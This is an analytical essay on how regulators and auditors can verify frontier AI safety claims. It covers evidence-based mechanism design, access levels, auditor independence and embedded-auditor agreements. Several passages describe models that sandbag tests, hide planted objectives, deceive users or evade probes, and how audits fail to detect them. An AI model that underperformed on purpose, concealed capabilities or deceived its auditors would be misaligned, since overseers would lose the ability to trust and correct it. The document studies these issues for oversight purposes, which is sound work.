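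Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, imagine a government deciding whether to approve, shrink or cancel a construction project. The construction firm and an environmental group both know how much damage the project would do. But whatever the damage, the firm wants to build and the group wants to stop the project. The government therefore can't infer the damage from their preferences and has to rely on what they can prove.

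In 2012, Ben-Porath and Lipman proposed the basic condition for this kind of problem, which they called measurability. A rule can treat two situations differently only if at least one party has different evidence available in them. Otherwise the parties could say and show the same things in both situations, and would want the same things, so any equilibrium in one would also be an equilibrium in the other.

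Banerjee and colleagues proved that meeting this condition is also sufficient, even with only two parties and a very small difference in evidence. They assume that all the parties know the true situation, that everyone knows what evidence exists in each situation, and that a party can present all its evidence at once. The regulator must also know the most that any party could gain from a different outcome, so that it can threaten large enough fines, though nobody pays them in equilibrium.

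A dangerous model can behave as well as a safe one in every test that the rules permit, and still do something dangerous in a situation those tests don't cover. If the test results are the only evidence, a rule that approves the safe model will also approve the dangerous one. Larger fines don't change this, and neither does a second auditor with the same access. The regulator has to allow a different kind of test, or ask for records in which the two models differ. The new evidence is sufficient if only the safe model's developer can produce it, because the regulator can then refuse any model that comes without it.

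Test results also depend partly on luck, which makes the condition stricter. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study parties who know the true situation but don't know what evidence the others will turn up. They define a perfect deception as a lie that the parties can support by sometimes withholding some of their evidence, so that their reports have exactly the same probabilities as if the lie were true. If such a deception is possible and no evidence that might turn up would disprove the lie, a rule must give the same outcome in the true situation and the pretended one. Banerjee and Chen call this condition No Perfect Deceptions and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

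Suppose a round of tests finds a violation in 10 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones, and the developer keeps the logs. A violation is more likely in a dangerous model, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If the developer of a dangerous model hides a violation two thirds of the time, it will report one with probability 10 per cent, the same as an honest developer of a safe model, so no rule can guarantee the right decision about both.

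Giving an auditor its own copy of the logs doesn't automatically solve this, because the auditor could hide violations too. Banerjee and Chen want rules that work whatever the parties' motives are. A regulator with good reason to trust the auditor can do better, but it then relies on the auditor's motives as well as the evidence.

Changing the form of the evidence can also make perfect deception impossible, even when the tests and the models stay the same. Suppose the regulator accepts only a complete, uneditable record of the test round. A clean record is then evidence in itself, and 90 per cent of safe models have one, compared with 70 per cent of dangerous models. A developer can withhold a clean record but can't create one, so dangerous models can't reach the 90 per cent rate of safe ones.

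Banerjee and Chen use bets to exploit such differences. In their example, someone who knows that a deck is missing one black card takes a bet that pays her 99 cents if the next card is red and loses her a dollar if it is black. With a full deck she would lose half a cent on average, but with the card missing she gains about one and a half cents. Her willingness to bet is therefore evidence about the deck, even though no single card proves anything. An auditor who knew that a model was dangerous could similarly bet against the developer's claims.

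The theorem depends on quite strong assumptions. There must be at least two parties, and in the basic version they all know the true situation. Their evidence must be independent once the situation is fixed, and they must be able to submit all of it. The regulator must know how likely each piece of evidence is in each situation, and roughly how much is at stake for the parties. Banerjee and Chen say they don't intend their rule as a simple, practical procedure.

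Few of these assumptions hold for frontier AI. Nobody knows the real equivalents of 10 and 30 per cent. METR's investigators couldn't read everything OpenAI gave them, so handing over all the evidence at once doesn't ensure that anyone will take it in. Most importantly, it may be that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, in which case nobody has a reason to take the bet. The clean record is still useful as ordinary statistical evidence, but relying on it alone would let 70 per cent of the dangerous models through.

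Banerjee and Chen also extend their result to parties who are unsure of the situation, provided that anything one party knows can be worked out from what the others know. This condition fits a case like the Hugging Face breach somewhat better, because the victim had its own logs, but it doesn't fit a model that only its developer has seen.

The theory's impossibility results are more useful to regulators because they don't depend on anyone being well informed. If fully informed parties couldn't prove the difference between two models, less informed parties can't either.

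### What a success or a failure proves

Success at a task is stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure. If a model finds and exploits a flaw in a piece of software, this shows it has the ability to do so, provided that nobody helped it and it hadn't memorised the answer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have prompted it badly or given it poor tools. The model may also have been trained to refuse such tasks, or it may have deliberately underperformed.

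Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory on this asymmetry: an AI agent can hide capabilities but can't fake them. They formalise it with an idea from Green and Laffont (1986), that the claims a person can make depend on what is true of that person. A more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, so the stronger agent can pretend to be the weaker one, but not the reverse.

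A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the model has the ability at 50 per cent, and that a model with the ability would fail the test 40 per cent of the time, while a model without it would always fail. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 29 per cent (0.4 ÷ 1.4). After three independent failures, it would fall to about 6 per cent. But the failures may all have the same cause. If 40 per cent of capable models would fail every time because of a bad prompt or reluctance to show the ability, the probability stays at about 29 per cent however many more failures the regulator sees. To learn more, a tester has to change the prompt, the tools or the model's incentives.

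This asymmetry helps explain why developers prove some facts better than others. A developer that wants to sell a coding model needs to show that the model can code, and a successful test does that. The same developer may want to reassure a regulator that the model can't help make a biological weapon. No single result proves this, so the developer must argue that its testers tried hard enough to get the model to help. A test in which the model did help would settle the question, but the developer has a reason not to look for that result or publish it.

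*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes "verification", meaning limits on which claims an agent can substantiate, from "monitoring", meaning technology that produces evidence about what the agent is like or what it does. A test that an agent must pass to get extra permissions is verification, because an agent without the required skill can't pass it. Logs of the agent's later work are monitoring, and they may reveal an ability that the agent or its developer didn't show in the test.

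The rules also affect whether a model has a reason to show its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a designer who tests an agent and then decides what it may do. In their very simplified model, misalignment is the gap between the action the agent prefers and the one humans want. If more capable agents have smaller gaps, the designer can do as well as if it knew each agent's abilities and aims. If they have larger gaps, testing is useless, and the designer can do no better than to give every agent the same permissions. This is probably because the designer would want to restrict the more capable agents more, and they could avoid this by failing the test.

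Bergemann and colleagues' analysis concerns AI agents that act strategically, and it is uncertain how well that describes current models, but it applies quite naturally to companies. Suppose a safety rule requires expensive safeguards once a model passes a test of dangerous ability. The developer chooses the prompts and how hard its staff try to elicit the ability, so it can leave the ability undiscovered without lying.

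## What auditors can find at each level of access

An auditor with its own access to a model can choose the prompts and count the violations itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of how thoroughly the model was tested. But an auditor can't answer every question a regulator has from the model's replies, and some questions can't be answered even with access to the weights.

### Black-box access

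An auditor without access before release can find a dangerous ability only after people have started using the product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of queries may leave the auditor with too few results for reliable statistics.

Black-box access before release solves much of this, especially if the developer also supplies a version trained not to refuse and lets the auditor switch off the filters. The auditor can then estimate what the model could do in the worst case and how much of that the safeguards stop. The chain of thought may also show whether a model failed at a task or declined to try. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access can include the chain of thought, although other researchers class it as grey-box.

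An auditor with black-box access can check the claimed rate of fewer than 1 in 1,000 by running the agent on tasks the auditor has written and counting the forbidden actions. The auditor can't easily tell why the agent took those actions, or whether the rate would hold on tasks the auditor didn't think of. The auditor also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer will release.

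### Grey-box and white-box access

With grey-box access, an auditor may see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of typing a forbidden command at a particular step. An auditor who sees only outputs would need thousands of tries to measure this chance, while one who sees the probabilities can read it more or less directly from them. The advantage is smaller for a long run, because many different sequences of steps can lead to a forbidden action and the auditor still has to sample them.

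With white-box access, the auditor can also build a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates, for instance, whether the model is being deceptive. The auditor can also train the model further, which can show whether a model that fails a test has the ability after all. If training on a few worked examples produces expert performance, the model probably had most of the skill already.

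A probe needs examples of honest and deceptive behaviour to learn from, and the auditor may not have examples of the kind of deception that matters. The weights also show only the result of training, not which data or rewards produced it.

### Training data, documents and staff

An auditor with access to the training data can check whether it contains the test questions and whether the developer really filtered out dangerous material. Records of the developer's own tests let the auditor repeat some of them and see whether the published scores were typical or the best of many attempts.

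Auditors need documents and interviews because accurate findings about a model can still lead them to wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer has many models, and the auditor may have examined the best-behaved one. The developer may give the same model new tools or a looser filter after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many steps together. A company can also protect its product well but keep the model's weights on poorly defended servers.

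Company records and interviews may reveal problems that auditors couldn't find in the weights of the audited model. Records of computing use may reveal a training run that the company didn't mention, and approval logs or interviews may show that staff released a model before finishing the required tests.

Even so, staff can only write down or tell an auditor what they noticed. OpenAI, for example, didn't realise at first that its own agents had carried out the July 2026 breach.

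### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each row of the table includes the access allowed in the rows above it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought and raw scores; filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
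| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; some training data; computing records; safety cases; staff from several departments | Repeating some internal tests; extensive attacks; looking for sandbagging; checking that the audited model matches the released one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
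| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams; physical checks of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value. It might report that a three-week audit found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could catch careless work or cherry-picked results in the areas it samples, but it would probably miss a secret training run or a long effort to conceal something.

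An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, unless the company has compromised the monitoring. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 auditor could run its own test of the 1 in 1,000 claim. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the developer's runs and check a sample of the logs. A regulator would want something closer to AAL-3 to be fairly confident that the developer isn't hiding a less favorable set of runs.

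At the start of 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that audits had reached in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. Many assessments did not reach it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

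Some auditors have had deeper access since then, but it doesn't fit the levels neatly. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI used the kind of internal records that belong to AAL-2 or above, but it lasted six days, and the investigators couldn't query the main model, which even AAL-1 would normally allow. The employee-like access that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 may be closer to AAL-2, though it is too early to tell. Neither arrangement gives an auditor the authority over the whole company that AAL-3 requires.

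The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, which gives European regulators some room to ask for more access. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates or low-risk models, grey-box access for large jumps in ability, and white-box access when a decision to release the model depends on the result. They think all three could count as appropriate under the Code. If the AI Office accepted black-box access for major releases too, European auditors would get little more than most evaluators already get.

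### Looking for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025. A team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, but a team that could only send queries and read replies through an API did not.

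This is good evidence that deeper access can help auditors find problems they would otherwise miss. It doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, since the successful team had both. The distinction matters to regulators because developers may be willing to share one but not the other.

Later experiments suggest that the level of access is less decisive. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. The researchers then gave an AI investigator various auditing tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts for the model being tested, which in principle requires only the ability to query it.

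The difficulty of an audit also depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. Further training not to confess made the models harder to audit. An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know how a bad tendency arose, or whether there is one, so the success rate for one kind of planted behaviour is weak evidence of the chance of finding another kind.

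In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors deeper access in stages. One team prepared five models from the same open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

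The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

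Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This matters less if the regulator mainly wants to know what a model can do. A high score after so little training suggests the ability is within easy reach, whatever the reason for the earlier low score. The regulator would need other evidence, perhaps from training records, to decide whether the model or its developer had been hiding the ability.

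The game involved only one team of auditors and one base model, so its scores aren't general success rates. The model builders acted as a dishonest developer and directly trained models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. They also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

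### How far data and computing power can replace access

If a developer refuses deeper access, an auditor might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how well this trade would work by simulating the auditor with a probe, here a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the target model the probe had access to, the number of queries it was allowed and the probe's size.

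The results are plotted as level curves, which work like contour lines on a map. Every point on a curve is a mix of resources that gives the same quality of audit. An auditor can make up for less access with more data where the curve slopes, but more access makes no difference where it runs parallel to the access axis.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

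The results were very different when the auditor had to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's response to another input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored each probe by how often it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

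Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. The cheating in this experiment was quite careful, because the substitute answer closely matched the real one in confidence. Without this matching, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how skilfully the developer cheats.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt, hidden from the probe, told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts. The table gives the average scores for the largest probe, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

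| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, so thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. After the first hidden layer, further access added very little. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

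The number of transcripts needed to make up for having no access to hidden layers varied between models. For Mistral, the smallest of the four, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A rule based on the access needed to audit one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, averaging 0.67 with full access and the most data. In one test, a user said they wanted to cause harm and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by picking an answer it would not normally give. With only the text and word probabilities, the probes scored 0.57 on Llama and 0.56 on Mistral. With all the hidden layers, the scores fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. But more access often helped on other kinds of lie, such as when Llama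 gave false descriptions of itself and full access raised the score from 0.73 to 0.81.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the probes to learn features specific to the lies in their training data. If so, the problem is how the probes used the access. An auditor can always ignore a hidden layer, so more access can't make the best possible audit worse. But an auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect won't know which information to ignore.

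The study has several other limits:

- Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are a long way from a frontier model.
- The researchers knew the right answers and could train the probes on them. Real auditors often can't.
- The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might do more with the same resources. A method that made better use of outputs could shrink the advantage of hidden layers, and a method that made better use of deep layers could increase it.

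Goyal and colleagues also showed diminishing returns only for hidden layers. They didn't vary access to training data, internal documents or staff, so a developer can't use their results to justify withholding these. To check the claim of 1 in 1,000, an auditor would probably learn more from additional runs and the full logs than from a tenth hidden layer.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers' most obvious worry is that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the company's safeguards. But more limited access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract training data and to train imitations of frontier models. According to Charnock and colleagues, word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design.

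An evaluator who works with several laboratories may also unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Training data and logs may contain personal information. Brundage and colleagues point out that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material. A dishonest evaluator could also plan an attack using a model that doesn't refuse requests, or tell others about the filters' weaknesses.

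Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation if an evaluator's findings become public. This harm to the developer is real, but it is a poor reason to keep an auditor out, because the findings that would embarrass the company are often the ones a regulator most needs.

Most technical safeguards let auditors use information without taking it away. With structured access, auditors send queries and analyses through an interface while the model weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors can read sensitive documents in a supervised room on the company's premises, using temporary accounts that record which files they open. Companies planning a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest.

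A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer. Hiding the tests prevents the developer from training the model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried using enclaves this way with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

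These methods don't remove every risk. An interface that returns word probabilities still reveals something about the model's design, even if nobody can download the weights. A developer that runs the interface could also send the auditor false internal data. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder to fake than a single output, since many layers would have to be consistent with one another. But an auditor would need a fairly sophisticated probe and many samples to notice an inconsistency.

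The safeguards also take time from a few specialists at the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards and a single contact person would reduce this burden, and they conclude that the benefits of wider access might well outweigh the drawbacks.

Confidentiality is therefore a strong objection to giving an auditor its own copy of the weights, but a much weaker one to supervised work on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do. This inference has a similar weakness to the inference from silence in Grossman's example, because a developer with valuable secrets and a safe model may also refuse. An auditor can partly correct for this by first offering a supervised room or a structured query. If the developer refuses those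 too, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

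## Whether auditors are free to find and report bad news

A regulator may learn very little from an audit report, even if the auditor had excellent access, because the company under audit may have chosen the auditor, may be paying for the audit, and may have the right to edit the report.

### How a report loses value

Suppose half of all models have a dangerous flaw, and an auditor finds it in 80 per cent of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If an equally skilled auditor reports only half of the flaws it finds, the chance after a clean report is 37.5 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.8). If it never reports a flaw, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

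Pressure on auditors mostly makes reassuring reports less credible. When an auditor that depends on a developer reports that the developer's model is dangerous, the regulator still has good reason to believe it. The pressure also hurts developers with safe models, because a clean report no longer sets them apart.

A developer's choice of auditor can mislead a regulator even if every auditor is honest. If three auditors each independently miss a given flaw 20 per cent of the time, a developer that hires all three in confidence and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.8³). As with hand-picked test scores, the regulator can correct for this only if it knows how many audits the developer commissioned.

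A company that can leave an audit quietly may be able to keep bad news out of the published report. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which companies gave it non-public information for a joint report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether any company left because it expected bad findings.

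Auditors can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). An auditor that loses this access can't do its work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their report on the Hugging Face breach, but disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Other auditors in the same position probably feel the same pressure.

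Developers control auditors most directly when they can edit what auditors publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. A month earlier, METR had called it "a meaningful improvement" that companies had no right to approve its joint report.

Readers can partly allow for redactions if someone they trust has read the full text. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and published an assessment of the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This kind of check makes it harder for a developer to pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret, though readers still can't see the missing evidence.

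### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors, though it comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system there.

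Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

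The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Duflo and colleagues hadn't changed the pollution limits, so the plants seem to have cleaned up because they expected the regulator to see more accurate readings.

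The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The rechecks were probably important, and they are harder to copy in AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar number, but if an auditor reports no sign that a model works covertly against its developer, a second auditor may have to repeat months of reading to check.

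Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. Frontier AI has only a few auditors, with different specialities, and a team that studies a model's internal activity can't easily replace one that reviews company records. Central payment should be easier to arrange. Anthropic said in September 2026 that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

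### Paying auditors to catch violations

A regulator that controls auditors' pay still has to decide what to pay for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that paying auditors for each violation they catch can backfire, even though it would give them a reason to look hard. They use evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy whatever has worked for others. In their model, AI companies choose whether to take safety risks, and private regulators, who do much the same job as auditors, choose how much to invest in detecting those risks.

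Bova and colleagues use the term "bounty incentive" for paying auditors only when they catch a violation. Such a bounty can destroy the market for careful auditing if the audits work, because developers respond by complying more often. Suppose a careful audit costs $3 million and catches 80 per cent of violators, and the government pays $10 million per catch. The auditor breaks even if 37.5 per cent of the developers it audits are violators (0.375 × 0.8 × $10 million = $3 million). As auditors get better at catching violations, more developers comply, and the violation rate falls below that level. Careful auditors then lose money on average, so they cut corners or leave the market, and developers can go back to taking risks.

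Their alternative is a "vigilant incentive". The government pays the auditor unless it discovers that the auditor missed a violation it should have caught. Auditors can then stay in business even when most developers behave well.

However, the threat of losing the fee may not be enough to make auditors careful. Suppose a careless audit costs nothing and catches 10 per cent of violators, while a careful one still costs $3 million and catches 80 per cent. If 5 per cent of developers are violators and half of all missed violations later come to light, a careful audit lowers the auditor's risk of a penalty by only 1.75 percentage points (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7). The penalty would have to be about $171 million to make the careful audit worthwhile, which is far more than a small nonprofit could pay.

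Rechecks like those in Gujarat reduce this problem because they measure an auditor's accuracy at clean plants as well as dirty ones. An AI regulator could do something similar by mixing models with planted behaviour in with real ones and paying auditors partly according to how many of the planted ones they identify. Auditors who don't know in advance which models these are have a reason to examine all of them carefully. This could work for tests of models, but it wouldn't work nearly as well for auditors who read a company's records in its offices.

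### The embedded auditors of autumn 2026

Embedded auditors work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or longer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and the company also endorsed "editorial independence".

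On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict editorial control over reports, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, although Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

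One proposal for protecting trade secrets was for company staff to watch the auditors as they worked, but employees might not speak frankly with a colleague watching. Another was to bar auditors embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This seems more reasonable, but auditors would find it harder to compare companies and could become more dependent on a single one.

Anthropic announced agreements with Accenture, a consulting company, on 18 September and with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire studies what happens inside models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), on the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors that Mowshowitz quotes, and on press reports,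 chiefly Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Agreement | Access | Duration | Funding | Choice of staff | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Not reported | METR's own funds | Six METR employees; Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
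| Anthropic and Accenture | Comparable to an employee's in principle; details still open in October | Not reported; investment planned over five years | Anthropic pays Accenture | Not reported | Still open in October; Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Not reported | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
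| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Not reported | Six Apollo staff, who can speak to employees OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and results, and safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not reported | Access to researchers OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
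| OpenAI and Goodfire | Internal activity of models, including during training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the auditor the most freedom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares it to bank regulators stationing permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process practiced for decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is questioning how much METR can read, not whether it can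 report what it finds.

Anthropic's other auditors have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and auditors in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A developer may reasonably require a new auditor to show that it can keep secrets before giving it more access. But an auditor hoping to move up a tier also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that decides whether it does, so the lowest tier gives the least protection from the developer's influence to the reports that need it most.

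Accenture's independence is doubtful for other reasons. Anthropic pays it directly, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude. On the day Accenture's role as an embedded evaluator was announced, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for such evaluators. According to AFP, one condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears not to meet it. Its size gives it some protection, since it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. It also plans to audit other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

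David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August, it reported in its list of updates that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money from elsewhere, it can risk upsetting a developer, but personal ties can affect an auditor's judgment even without payment. Regulators should probably give more weight to METR's findings if an auditor without those ties also reaches them.

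### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's terms for METR. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team.

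These rules matter most for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Suppose an engineer wants to tell an assessor that her team released a model before finishing the required tests. She can do this privately only if OpenAI has approved her. Even then, Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but a regulator might not learn what OpenAI declined to confirm.

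A fair reason for requiring confirmation is that one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and a published accusation is hard to take back. Apollo's terms allow it to look for a second source or a document, but it might find neither, because OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can approach and can withhold records for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview and that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

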